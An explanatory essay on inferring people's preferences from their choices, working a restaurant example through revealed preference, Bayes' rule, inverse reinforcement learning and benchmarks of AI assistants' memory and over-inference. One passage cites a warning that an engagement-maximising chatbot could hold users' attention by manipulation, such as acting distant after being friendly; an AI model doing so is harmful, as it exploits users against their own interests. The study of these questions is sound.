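# Inferring what makes people happy from their past choices, and how biased or sparse data lead to wrong preferences

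## The inference from a choice to what makes a person happy

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from their past choices. Economists do this with purchases, and builders of AI systems do it with clicks, orders and conversations, usually hoping to please the person next time. For example, a diner orders mushroom risotto at a restaurant that also serves steak, and the diner's AI assistant saves the note "dislikes meat".

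The note may well be true, since people who dislike meat do order risotto. But it goes a long way beyond a plate of rice. Getting from the order to a happier diner takes five steps:

1. A system records an event. The record can leave out other events that matter, such as the steak the diner cooked at home the night before.
2. The system treats the record as a choice among options. The kitchen may have run out of steak, in which case the diner never turned it down.
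3. It treats the choice as a preference. The diner may have misread the menu, or ordered whatever the rest of the table was having.
4. It treats the preference as a lasting trait. A wish for something light on a hot evening can be gone by the weekend.
5. It treats the trait as a guide to happiness. People can prefer a thing, get it and feel no better for it.

Small doubts add up along this chain. If, for illustration, each of the five steps has a 90% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the chance that all five hold is only about 59%.

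### Preference, dislike, happiness and welfare

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, so it always involves a comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) contrasts it with concepts such as "good" or "desired", which evaluate a single item. Dislike also evaluates a single item, because it is a negative attitude to a thing and takes more than ranking that thing below something else. A diner who loves steak but loves risotto slightly more will order the risotto. So will a diner who can barely face either dish but finds the steak worse. Anyone who notes from this order that the diner "dislikes meat" is therefore inferring an attitude from a ranking and generalizing from one steak to all meat.

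Any ranking also depends on the choice set, which is the options the person knew about and could take at the time. If a diner never turned to the menu page with the steak on it, the steak was not in the choice set.

Happiness commonly means either how good a person's experience feels or how satisfied they say they are with their life. Welfare is a broader term for how well a person's life goes for them. Philosophers disagree about what it consists of, and this matters for the fifth step. The Stanford entry describes a material view (food, shelter, healthcare), a view on which people are better off the more of their wishes come true, and a view that identifies welfare with a mental state such as happiness. An assistant that has the diner's preferences right has little left to establish if welfare is the satisfaction of wishes, but if welfare is a mental state, it must still find out whether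 the preferred dish improves that state, which the order alone does not show.

### Revealed preference

The practice of inferring preferences from choices comes from economics, where it began as a way to avoid talking about feelings. Hands traces this history in *The Road to Rationalization*. The consumer theory of the 1870s explained demand by utility, which meant felt pleasure and pain. Critics objected that nobody could observe such feelings. In the 1930s and 1940s, economists kept the idea that people maximise utility but reduced utility to a ranking of options from better to worse, with no amounts of pleasure attached. Paul Samuelson went further in 1938 and proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to the mind.

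In revealed preference theory, a person reveals a preference for A over B by choosing A when B is available. The theory also requires consistency, so someone who has chosen A over B should choose B only when A is unavailable. A diner who orders risotto on Monday and steak on Tuesday from an identical menu violates this requirement, and no single ranking fits both choices. Samuelson included this condition when he returned to the idea in 1948, writing that a consumer's market behaviour reveals a preference pattern "if there is such a consistent pattern".

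Economists and philosophers still argue over what a revealed preference is. Behaviourists hold that preferences merely describe patterns of choice. Mentalists reply that preferences are states of mind and choices are actions, so a choice is at best evidence of a preference. The behaviourist reading makes the third step of the chain safe by definition, but a summary of past orders doesn't show how the diner feels about steak. Anyone who wants to please the diner needs the mentalist reading and has to accept that the evidence can mislead. They are also, in effect, bringing back pleasure, which economists had spent decades removing from their theories, and revealed preference theory doesn't help them infer it.

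The best argument for relying on choices concerns autonomy, a person's ability to decide important matters for themselves. As Hendrycks (2025) presents it in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, looking at what people choose spares others from guessing what they want. It also guards against paternalism, which means limiting people's choices for their own supposed good. The argument assumes that people are typically the best judges of what is good for them. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, adds the practical advantage that a machine can obtain data about behaviour.

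Hendrycks points out that a person who buys a defective used car does not prefer defective cars, and that a smoker who wants to quit acts against that wish with each cigarette. A choice shows how a person ranks the options as they understand them, and that understanding may be wrong. Gabriel doubts that revealed preferences carry much authority over what a machine should do, and suggests that satisfying them may be only a very weak proxy for happiness or even for autonomy.

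The autonomy argument also works much better for a choice someone is making now than for a prediction built on that choice. A diner who orders risotto should get risotto. But an assistant that drops every steakhouse from next week's suggestions because of that one order has narrowed the diner's options without asking, which is close to the paternalism the argument was supposed to prevent.

### Bayes' rule and inverse reinforcement learning

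A choice is evidence, so Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, is the natural way to interpret it. The rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence (the prior) by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This gives the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the evidence. Evidence favors one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under that hypothesis. A dislike of meat and a fondness for mushrooms would both make a risotto order likely, and if they make it equally likely, the order does not help decide between them.

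To apply the rule, somebody has to say how probable each order would be for a person with given tastes. That assumption is the choice model. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the most common one in machine learning is Boltzmann rationality, under which better options are more likely but never certain:

probability of choosing an option ∝ exp(α × value of the option to the person)

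The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and α sets how reliably the person picks what they value most. At α = 0 they choose at random, and as α grows, the probability that they pick the best option approaches 1. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe preference inference as running such a model backwards. The inference starts from a prior over what the person might value and uses the observed choices to compute a posterior.

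Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea in machine learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent values it (economists call this a utility function), and the machine learns behaviour that earns a high total. Chess needs only three numbers, 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, but nobody knows how to write down the reward function for scrambling an egg or choosing a restaurant. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) therefore starts from behaviour, assumes that it is optimal, and computes a reward function that would make it so.

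Ng and Russell found that many reward functions fit any given behaviour. One that values all outcomes equally always fits, because under it nothing the agent does is a mistake. To choose between candidates, they preferred reward functions that separate the observed behaviour as sharply as possible from the alternatives. This tie-breaker is sensible, but the researchers added it themselves rather than deriving it from the behaviour.

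The formula above has a similar gap, because adding the same amount to the value of every option leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Values of 4 for risotto and 3 for steak predict the same orders as −3 for risotto and −4 for steak, even though the diner enjoys steak in the first case and loathes it in the second. The orders therefore show how much more the diner values risotto than steak, but not whether the diner dislikes meat, which depends on whether steak's value is below zero.

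Economists had meanwhile developed nearly the same method, called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two traditions and find that both arrive at the same formula for choice probabilities. Economists use it to predict how people would respond to a policy with little precedent, such as a cut in Denmark's long-standing high tax on new cars, while engineers mostly use it to train machines from human demonstrations. Both assume that people act to get the most of what they value, given what they believe.

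### Revealed, stated and idealised preferences

Hendrycks's textbook also uses a restaurant example. A customer who reads the menu and picks a grilled chicken salad over a steak or a plate of spaghetti reveals a preference for the salad, "at least in that specific context and time". That qualification is easy to miss, and the note on the risotto diner went wrong by dropping it. Hendrycks also points out that wanting ice cream for dessert does not mean wanting it at every meal, and that choosing comfortable shoes for a hike does not predict what someone will wear to a formal event.

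An assistant could also ask the diner, who might well reply that they like steak but had it for lunch. Preferences that people report when asked are called stated preferences. Hendrycks thinks weakness of will affects them less, because a person answering a question is at some distance from the temptation. But people adjust their answers towards what sounds admirable, and they can misunderstand the options in a questionnaire as easily as those on a menu. Much current AI training relies on stated preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a system's outputs, and developers use the rankings to adjust the system.

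Idealised preferences are those a person would have if suitably informed and free of distortions such as manipulation or weakness of will. Suppose the diner is a vegetarian and the kitchen makes its risotto with chicken stock. The diner's revealed preference is for the risotto, but their idealised preference is almost certainly for something else. This looks like the best of these targets, but nobody has a settled procedure for finding it. Hendrycks imagines a country music fan whose idealised preference is for opera, but who is miserable whenever they listen to it. Insisting on opera would again be paternalistic, this time justified by what a hypothetical version of the fan would prefer. In practice, idealised preferences are more useful as a reason to distrust a particular record, for example when the diner may not have known about the stock, than as something an assistant could compute.

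### Where systems make these inferences now

Recommendation systems are the oldest large-scale case. Evans and colleagues give the example of social networks, which use past behaviour to select the stories, advertisements and potential contacts each person sees. Such systems often treat engagement as revealed preference, so a user who keeps scrolling is assumed to want more of the same. Hendrycks warns that a chatbot built to maximise engagement could hold people's attention by unsavoury means, such as acting distant after being friendly, and leave them worse off for the extra hours. In a more benign case, navigation, Rawat and Rust describe a model of travellers' route preferences that researchers estimated from 110 million Google Maps trips. The model weighs traffic and distance against things like hills and scenery. They believe it is the largest published real-world application of inverse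 reinforcement learning.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can all retain information from past conversations to personalise later ones. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) concludes that the system has more control than the user over what ChatGPT stores. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) distinguishes memories, which are facts taken from what the user said, from inferences, which are conclusions the user never stated. "Ordered risotto on Friday" is a memory and "dislikes meat" is an inference, but they look alike when stored as short sentences in the same file.

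Some designers try to control this step. A prompt reproduced in *MemBubble* (2026) instructs a model to extract durable likes and dislikes, skip one-off requests and passing moods, and ground every item in the user's exact words. It also describes extracting nothing as "a valid and common answer". A model strictly following these rules would probably store nothing about the risotto. But the prompt also allows implicit traits if they are "well-grounded", and how much support a single order provides is disputed.

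The most ambitious proposal is for AI systems to learn human values in general from human behaviour. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, argues that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, should begin uncertain about what they are, and should treat behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. He models this as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share one payoff but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts from a prior and updates it as the two interact. Unlike in plain inverse reinforcement learning, the person takes the machine into account when choosing how to act, so a diner who knew about the file might order a steak now and then to correct it.

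Critics deny that preferences can stand in for values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* holds that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that current training methods wrongly treat preferences as uniform and unchanging.

Some work on assistance games allows preferences to change. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a repeated game in which the person's preference can differ from round to round and the assistant sees only what the person does. They prove that, over enough rounds, a suitable pair of learning methods will earn at least about 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The guarantee requires the person to follow a prescribed method too, and diners don't do this. It also assumes that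 the assistant observes the shared reward after every round, but most diners don't tell anyone how much they enjoyed the meal.

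## What a single order shows

When someone orders risotto, how confident an assistant should be that they dislike meat depends on how common that dislike is, how often people who have it order a meatless dish, and how often everyone else does. This section's example uses invented numbers for all three.

Suppose one diner in ten dislikes meat. These diners order a meatless dish 95% of the time, and everyone else does so 30% of the time. Out of 1,000 diners, 100 dislike meat, and 95 of them order a meatless dish. So do 270 of the other 900. Of the 365 diners who order a meatless dish, 95, or 26%, dislike meat.

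So one order should more than double the assistant's estimate of the probability that the person dislikes meat, from 10% to 26%. But if the assistant writes "dislikes meat" after every such order, it will be wrong about three times in four.

For a run of orders it is easier to put Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

odds after the order = odds before × (chance of the order if the diner dislikes meat ÷ chance of the order if not)

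The odds that the diner dislikes meat start at 1 to 9. Each meatless order multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.2, if the orders are independent. Independence here means that among people with the same attitude to meat, one meatless order doesn't make the next any likelier. Two such orders raise the probability to 0.53, and three raise it to 0.78. A steak order multiplies the odds by 0.05 ÷ 0.70, or one fourteenth, so a steak after three meatless orders cuts the probability to 0.20. One steak outweighs two risottos because people who dislike meat rarely order steak, while people who like meat order risotto fairly often.

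### How a choice model produces a confident error

A second learner has the same prior but assumes that people who like meat almost never order a meatless dish, and so sets that probability at 0.02 instead of 0.30.

| Orders observed | Probability of dislike, using 0.30 | Probability of dislike, using 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One meatless | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Two meatless | 0.53 | 0.996 |
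| Three meatless | 0.78 | 0.9999 |
| Three meatless, then a steak | 0.20 | 0.998 |

Both learners received the same orders, so the difference between the columns comes entirely from the choice model. More data of the same kind make the second learner's inference worse. By the last row, the data include the diner eating a steak, but the second learner still assigns a 99.8% probability to the diner disliking meat.

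How would a designer arrive at 0.02? Probably by forgetting why people who like meat order something else. Suppose that of 100 such diners, the 30 who order a meatless dish have these reasons:

- 7 think the steak costs too much.
- 6 had meat yesterday and want a change.
- 6 take the waiter's recommendation.
- 5 had a late lunch and want something light.
- 3 object to how farms treat animals.
- 2 are keeping a religious rule.
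- 1 has an allergy to red meat.

A designer who considers only religion counts two people and enters 0.02. The calculation then attributes the other 28 orders to dislike. Even this list omits some influences, such as an ordering app that preselects a dish, a table of vegetarian friends, or a diner's decision to abandon the evening's plan on seeing the menu.

The note is wrong about the diners with a moral, religious or medical reason, but it still leads to the right recommendation, at least for a while, because none of them wants the steak tonight. However, someone who gives up meat for Lent may be delighted with a steak after Easter, and a vegetarian who misses bacon might love a good imitation, which would put off someone who dislikes the taste.

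The designer can check the 0.02 against the kitchen's totals. If one diner in ten dislikes meat, 0.02 implies that about 11% of all orders will be meatless, whereas 0.30 implies about 37%. If the real share is around a third, at least one of the second learner's assumptions is wrong. The totals alone don't show which one, because the designer could keep the 0.02 by assuming that 37% of diners dislike meat. Ruling that out would take a survey or other evidence about tastes.

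### Ranking steak second

The 26% is the probability that the diner dislikes meat. The order shows more directly that this diner preferred the risotto to the steak tonight. An assistant can be fairly sure of that preference and still think a dislike of meat unlikely, because in this example about three quarters of the people who pass over the steak have nothing against meat.

The steak may also have lost by very little. Overton, Evangelidis and Vosgerau (2025), in *People Believe If 90% Prefer A over B...*, illustrate this by counting possible ratings. If a person rates two options from 1 to 10, the first can beat the second in 45 ways. Nine of these have a gap of one point, only one has a gap of nine, and more than half have a gap of three or less. The researchers also found that small gaps were generally more common in real ratings of jokes, beers and films.

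They make an exception for things that people either love or hate, and for some diners meat is one of those. But the assistant needs a prior that reflects this, because it can't learn it from the risotto order.

In five studies, Barasz, Kim and John (2016), in *The Role of (Dis)similarity in (Mis)predicting Others' Preferences*, found that people expect someone who likes one thing to dislike a dissimilar thing. The same people report liking both a rustic lake holiday and an upscale city break, or both scholarly documentaries and action films, but they don't expect others to have such varied tastes. Inferring that someone dislikes steak because they ordered risotto is the same mistake.

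Kim suggests two remedies in Darden's *how we get others wrong*. One is to remember how broad your own tastes are. The other is to ask how many of 100 people who enjoyed the lake would dislike a night in the city, instead of picturing a single person. Counting 1,000 diners helps in the same way, because whoever is counting has to say what the other 270 were doing.

People can make a related mistake about their own choices. In *Memory and decision making interact to shape the value of unchosen options*, participants inferred that an option they had rejected had the opposite value to the one they chose, although they never saw the rejected option's outcome. A diner who enjoyed the risotto might therefore think a little less of a steak they didn't taste.

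A choice alone doesn't show how much more a person values one option than another, but the time they take to decide may help. *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* explains that a person will pick an option whether they value it twice or ten times as much as the alternative, but they decide faster when the gap is larger. An ordering app could record this time. A diner who takes two minutes to choose between risotto and steak probably values them similarly, though the delay doesn't show whether they like both or neither.

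### Orders that share a cause

The rise from 0.26 to 0.78 required three independent orders, but real orders often aren't independent. For example, a diner who has just had a tooth pulled might be unable to eat steak for a week. If they order risotto three times that week, all three orders have the same cause. Anyone in that position who orders it once will order it all three times, whatever they think of meat, so the second and third orders add no evidence and the probability stays at about a quarter.

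Some of the reasons in the list last much longer than a sore jaw. Suppose the six diners with a moral, religious or medical reason order meatless dishes every time, while the other 94 do so only for passing reasons that vary independently from one dinner to the next. The chance of a single meatless order is still 0.30, so the first risotto raises the probability of dislike to 0.26, as before. After three meatless orders, the probability is 0.56, instead of the 0.78 reached by a learner who treats orders as independent. That learner's estimate passes 0.9 at the fourth dinner and keeps rising. Here the probability never exceeds 0.59, however many meatless orders follow, because a committed vegetarian who likes the taste of steak would also produce a long run of them.

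The number of orders matters less than how many other explanations they rule out. Three risottos ordered in different months at different restaurants, one of which had a cheaper steak, are much stronger evidence that a diner likes risotto than three ordered in one week at the same table. Neither price nor a sore tooth nor a persuasive waiter can explain all of the orders in the first set. Orders that depend on each other can also be stronger evidence than independent ones. If the diner is known to like variety, for example, a second risotto in a row is less likely to be a passing whim.

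### How people interpret each other's choices

People often infer preferences from evidence as limited as a handful of dinners, and experiments suggest that they are good at it under the right conditions. The first estimate still gives reason for caution, because it was only 26% and depended on a guessed number.

Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) ran the most thorough test in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*. They gave 85 university students a set of 47 cards, each showing a choice someone had made between bags of candy. Each card had up to five bags and up to five kinds of candy, and the chosen bag always contained candy X. About half the students sorted the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser liked X. The others saw sets of electric shocks and judged how well the chooser tolerated shock X.

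Jern and colleagues compared these rankings with an inverse decision-making model. It uses the same kind of calculation as the diner example, but estimates how much a person values each candy instead of whether they dislike something. In the model, a bag is worth the sum of its candies' values, and choices between bags follow the Boltzmann formula. They did not tune any part of the model to the students' answers.

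For candy, the model's ranking and the students' average ranking had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. For shocks, the correlation was 0.90 when the researchers ranked choices by the estimated value of X, and 0.93 when they ranked them by the probability that X was the chooser's favourite.

Students found it most telling when the person chose a bag with a single X over a bag of four other candies. The least telling cards offered only one bag, so the person had no choice to make. Cards on which every bag contained an X ranked just above those. The closest match to risotto over steak, one X chosen over one other candy, ranked 34th of 47, counting from the weakest. According to the model, that choice raises the probability that X is the person's favourite of the five candies from 20% to 33%, while choosing X over the bag of four raises it to 90%.

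Jern and colleagues also tested a simpler model that ranked choices by how probable they would be if X were the person's favourite, and ignored how probable they would be otherwise. An assistant using this method would consider the 0.95 probability that someone who hates meat orders risotto, but ignore the 0.30 probability that anyone else does. The model ranks forced choices near the top, because someone who loves X and is offered only one bag, with X in it, is certain to take it. The students' rankings had a correlation of −0.51 with the model's, so they were clearly not reasoning this way.

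The main rival to the inverse model was an older idea from social psychology, that people judge a choice by its surface features. The researchers listed ten, such as how many candies the person took, how many they passed up, and whether X was in every bag. They fitted weights to these features on some of the cards and used them to predict the order of others. On the held-out cards, the correlation averaged 0.77 for candy and 0.69 for shocks, against 0.98 and 0.90 for the inverse model. The evidence for the inverse model is strong for candy but weaker for shocks, where a version of the rival with a penalty on unnecessary features reached 0.88, and a single feature predicted better than the inverse model for 21 of the 39 students in the analysis. Judging what people can put up with seems to be harder than judging what they like, and many students apparently used shortcuts.

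In the first of two smaller experiments, 160 people compared pairs of people who had each chosen a bag of candy. They inferred a weaker preference for candy X when the chosen bag also contained something else, and a stronger one when the chooser had passed up more candies. These two effects conflicted in one pair, where Lee chose a bag with X and another candy over two bags of two candies, while Rachel chose a bag with only X over two bags of one. Participants thought Rachel liked X more, as the model predicts. By the same logic, a diner's order of risotto is weaker evidence that they like risotto if it comes with a free dessert.

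In the second, 30 people treated a repeated choice as extra evidence of liking. If they had thought that choosers always take what they value most, the repeat would have added no evidence. People evidently allow for some randomness or hidden reasons in other people's choices, as the 0.30 does for the diner. But the model treats repeated choices as independent, so these results don't show whether people discount orders that share a cause.

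Participants in these tasks never had to judge whether the chooser disliked the candies left behind. The results show that people are good at estimating how much someone likes what they chose, but the lake-holiday studies suggest that people are much worse at judging how someone feels about the options they passed up.

Jern and colleagues' model also adds up the values of items as if the value of each didn't depend on the others. In *Learning Structured Preferences*, Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum studied choices where it does. They told 480 people about one choice between two bundles, for instance packages with different numbers of beach days and cruise days, and asked which of two new bundles the person should take. When the goods had to be used together, like bicycle wheels and frames, participants matched the proportion in the first choice. When either good could replace the other, they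 went for more of whichever seemed to be the favourite. Simple rules of thumb fitted these answers about as well as the full economic model, though the model better captured how strong people's leanings were. The choice of a main course can likewise depend on the rest of the meal. Ordering risotto after a beef starter is poor evidence that someone dislikes meat, but an assistant that stores only main courses will have no record of the starter.

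### What an observer has to know

Participants in the candy experiments had every option laid out in front of them, and people do worse without that. *Choice Set Size Neglect in Predicting Others' Preferences* (Hu, Moon and VanEpps, 2026) reports six experiments with 10,092 American adults. In the first, as Chicago Booth describes it, participants either chose a side dish from a menu of two or six, or watched someone else choose. Choosers liked their dish more when they had picked it from six, as one would expect, since a longer menu is more likely to include something they love. Observers did not adjust enough for menu size. They did better when they considered menus of several sizes together, or had to recall the menu's size before answering. So people can take the menu into account, but they often don't think of it unless reminded.

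Language models can do this too. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) showed several models from 2024 the 47 candy choices in pairs. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking correlated with the students' at 0.97 for candy and 0.87 for shocks. When it had to answer at once, the correlations fell to 0.65 and 0.51. Models have improved a great deal since then, so an assistant that writes "dislikes meat" after one risotto could probably do better. More likely, nobody gave it the menu or had it consider who else orders risotto.

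That paper's title refers to a second, less reassuring result. Liu and colleagues also asked the models to predict which of two gambles people would take. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, nearly always predicted the gamble with the higher average payout. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with that rule, while people's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48. An assistant that made the same assumption in a restaurant would expect people who like steak to order it almost every time, which is how a learner ends up with 0.02.

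An order with no context shows very little, as the sceptic says, but context can make a single order strong evidence or nearly worthless. Suppose the diner had gone to a steakhouse with twenty cuts of beef and one unappealing salad, and ordered the salad. Perhaps 3% of people who like meat would do that, so the probability that the diner dislikes meat would rise from 0.10 to 0.78, as far as it did after three independent risotto orders. The choice is like giving up the bag of four candies. The 3% is almost as low as the second learner's 0.02, but here the menu justifies it.

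Suppose instead that the assistant knows about the late lunch, and that 70% of people who like meat would order something meatless after one. Ordering the risotto then raises the probability that the diner dislikes meat only from 0.10 to 0.13. To tell these cases apart, the assistant needs a record of what else was on the menu and what kind of day the diner had had. If the file says only "dislikes meat", nobody who reads it later can redo the calculation.

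## From one choice to a lasting trait

If true, "dislikes meat" is a more useful note than "ordered the risotto on Friday", because it describes the person and applies to restaurants the diner has never visited. *PACIFIC* (2026) argues for storing traits for this reason. A friend who knows someone well can guess what they want without recalling every meal they have shared, and personality traits could similarly give an assistant a compact substitute for a year of conversations. Longer records don't necessarily help, either. In the paper's tests, a language model's accuracy fell slightly, from 61.75% to 59.5%, when it was given 25 of a person's preferences instead of 5.

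But people are too quick to explain choices by traits. Psychologists call this the fundamental attribution error. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), following a 1977 definition by Ross, describes it as giving too little weight to a person's situation and too much to their character. Someone makes this error if they attribute the diner's choice of risotto to character and ignore the price of the steak. To avoid it, an assistant has to work out which feature of the dish the diner wanted and how widely that preference applies.

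### Which feature mattered

The risotto was meatless, warm, cheap and quick. Any of these could have been the reason for ordering it. Warmth can't explain why the diner preferred it to the steak, which was warm too, but it might explain why they passed over the cold dishes.

Features are confounded when they always occur together in the options a person chooses, so that the choices don't show which one the person wanted. Ordering the same risotto from the same menu for a month wouldn't help, because it would have all four features every time. Other dishes can pull them apart. Suppose that at each of the next two dinners the diner has only two options:

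- At the first dinner, they can have a mushroom pie, which is meatless and warm but expensive and slow, or a ham sandwich, which is cheap and quick but cold.
- At the second, they can have a mozzarella salad, which is meatless and quick but cold and expensive, or a beef stew, which is warm and cheap but slow.

| What the diner cares about | First dinner | Second dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding meat | Pie | Salad |
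| Warm food | Pie | Stew |
| A low price | Sandwich | Stew |
| Quick service | Sandwich | Salad |

Each row has a different pair of dishes, so two orders are enough to identify the right explanation if the diner cares about exactly one feature and always acts on it. Real diners are less consistent. If the four explanations start out equally likely and the diner acts on the feature they care about 80% of the time, a pie followed by a salad raises the probability that they were avoiding meat from 25% to 64%. It would take more orders to infer the preferences of a diner who cares about several features at once.

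Woodward (2026), a Google executive, gives another example of confounded features in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, which announced a feature that lets the company's assistant draw on a user's email and photos. He warned that hundreds of photos of someone at a golf course might lead the assistant to infer that they love golf, when they are only there because they love their son. The number of photos doesn't help, because a parent who loves golf and a parent who puts up with it would both have hundreds. One photo of the parent at the son's swimming lesson would be more informative than another hundred from the golf course.

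### The Deep Value Benchmark

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) deliberately confounds features to test which ones language models pick up. In one example, a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, and all of these doctors happen to specialise in family medicine. An assistant that learns "wants a family doctor" will steer the patient away from a specialist who explains things well.

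In the benchmark, a user repeatedly chooses between two AI agents for a task such as legal work. Each agent's description combines a deep value (a moral duty or a social value) with a shallow preference (a matter of style). For instance, one user always picks the agent that avoids harm and gives regular feedback over the agent that corrects past errors and gives feedback only when necessary. The model under test receives 5, 20 or 40 such choices.

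Then the researchers swap the styles. The model must predict whether this user would pick an agent that avoids harm but rarely gives feedback, or one that corrects errors and gives feedback often. Choosing the first means the model has generalised from the value rather than the style. The deep value generalisation rate is the share of predictions that follow the value, and random guessing would score 0.50.

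All nine models scored below chance, averaging 0.30 and ranging from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. More examples made almost no difference, as expected when every example has the same confound. Size did not help either, since the smaller model did slightly better in three of the five same-family pairs. In a follow-up, telling the models to go by the user's underlying values raised the average only to 0.33. Asking them to write a rationale first lowered it to 0.25, apparently because the rationales focused on style.

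The models may not have been making a mistake. The examples fit both explanations equally well, so they give no reason to depart from 0.50, and any lean must come from a model's prior assumptions about people. Assuming that style matters isn't absurd, because people choose software for how it behaves, and values are harder to spot in a product description. Ashkinaze and colleagues concede that it isn't always reasonable to predict the choice that fits the value, and that a perfect confound is a worst case.

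The errors are harder to excuse in the test with explicit instructions, because the researchers had told the models which explanation to favour and they still mostly predicted the other one. The hard part seems to be working out which value is involved. In a separate check, the researchers named the value that the user put first, and language models picked the matching option 95% of the time.

The nine models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) includes a few later models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in a related test of whether models infer preferences that users never stated but that follow from the same reasons as their stated ones. The models rarely did this unprompted, although a reminder helped several.

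This bias towards surface features could badly mislead an assistant, because the data it learns from are full of them. An ordering app records the cuisine and price of every dish but has no field for the customer's reasons. Suppose the diner avoids meat out of concern for animals, and every meatless dish they have ordered so far happened to be Italian. An assistant with the same bias as these models would recommend spaghetti carbonara, which contains cured pork, ahead of a lentil curry.

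### Tonight, at this restaurant, or always

Even if the assistant knows that the diner chose the risotto because it had no meat, it doesn't know the scope of that preference, meaning the range of situations in which the diner has it. The diner may want a meatless dinner only tonight, whenever they eat at this restaurant, or always.

Each of these claims implies the one before it, so it can't be more probable than that one. Someone who always wants meatless food also wants it at this restaurant, and someone who always wants it here wanted it tonight. But wider claims are tempting to store because they predict more. The dislike of meat in the worked example, which reached only 26%, is one of the widest claims because it has no limit of time or place.

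Scope also includes whom a choice was for. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a companion paper to Woodward's announcement, lists known faults in the Google feature. The system might find a receipt for heavy metal tickets and start suggesting concerts to someone who bought them for their brother's birthday. It might also apply a real preference where it doesn't belong, which Google calls "tunnel vision". For example, a user who likes coffee shops and asks for an itinerary for Australia may get one built around coffee shops.

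Systems can also interpret a preference too narrowly. In another of Venkatachary's examples, a user tells the assistant "I don't usually eat steak", and a week later it suggests a steakhouse. The user had described a general habit, but the assistant acted as if the statement no longer applied.

Part of the problem is how systems store what they learn. *To Memories and Beyond* (2026) uses the term "preference flattening" for cases where a memory system treats a long-standing habit and a passing remark as equally important, which leaves the model no basis for choosing between them. Designers can add the missing information. In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to record each claim about a user with its evidence, its scope and whether it still holds. For example, an order for oat milk might get the scope "this delivery only".

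But a model that reads the record may still ignore when a preference applies. HabitusMem tested ten invented cases in which a user had a preference only when with their partner, but the request was for the user alone. All ten records stated the condition. A Qwen model followed it in all ten cases, while a DeepSeek model did so in only two. Ten cases are too few to estimate reliably how often this happens.

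A larger test gives similar results for some of the strongest models of 2026. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs of situations. The user's preference and request are the same in both situations, but the circumstances differ, so the preference should guide the answer in only one of them. Eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, wrote answers to both. They used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs, and got both answers right in only 4% to 18%. They did much better when picking from four ready-made replies, so they can often recognise when a preference doesn't apply, even though they still use it when writing their own answers.

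An AI judge scored the written answers, and some of its scores are debatable. In one case, a user who drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee is at a market counter with just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn and getting coffee at another shop later. The judge marked this as a failure, but someone who really drinks only hand-poured coffee might have been grateful for the advice.

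### Claims that begin with almost nothing

In all of these cases, the person had at least done or said something relevant. Language models also produce claims about people from far less evidence. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) introduces MirageBench, a test that measures over-inference, which means asserting something about a person that the evidence does not support.

The test uses 150 fictional users. Each has a profile of 15 attributes, such as diet, pets and living situation, but the model under test sees only three facts. One user works as a software engineer in Seattle, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat that knocked over a cup of coffee. A third of the users fit common stereotypes, a third defy them (one is a male kindergarten teacher who knits and can deadlift 500 pounds), and the rest do neither. Twelve models, ranging from the small Qwen3-8B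 to GPT-5.5, each did six tasks for every user, which produced 143,616 claims about the users. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the twelve, sorted the claims into four classes:

- **Grounded** claims restate what the user revealed. Someone who called their climbing trip amazing enjoys rock climbing.
- **Reasonable** claims go one common-sense step further. Someone who has been watching anime until 4 a.m. might be a night owl.
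- **Stereotype** claims rely on what people associate with a group. A software engineer has a modern, functional apartment.
- **Fabricated** claims have no support at all. The climber with the cat wants to meet someone who shares their passion for adventure.

Over-inferences (stereotypes and fabrications) made up 41.6% of the models' claims on average, ranging from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B. Fabrications were three times as common as stereotypes. Only about a quarter of claims were grounded. Over-inference was more common for users who fitted stereotypes (45%) than for those who defied them (37%).

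The task made a bigger difference than the model. This table gives the percentage of claims in each class, pooled across all twelve models:

| Task | Grounded | Reasonable | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 15.0 | 27.2 | 19.8 | 38.0 | 57.8 |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 12.0 | 39.8 | 7.8 | 40.4 | 48.2 |
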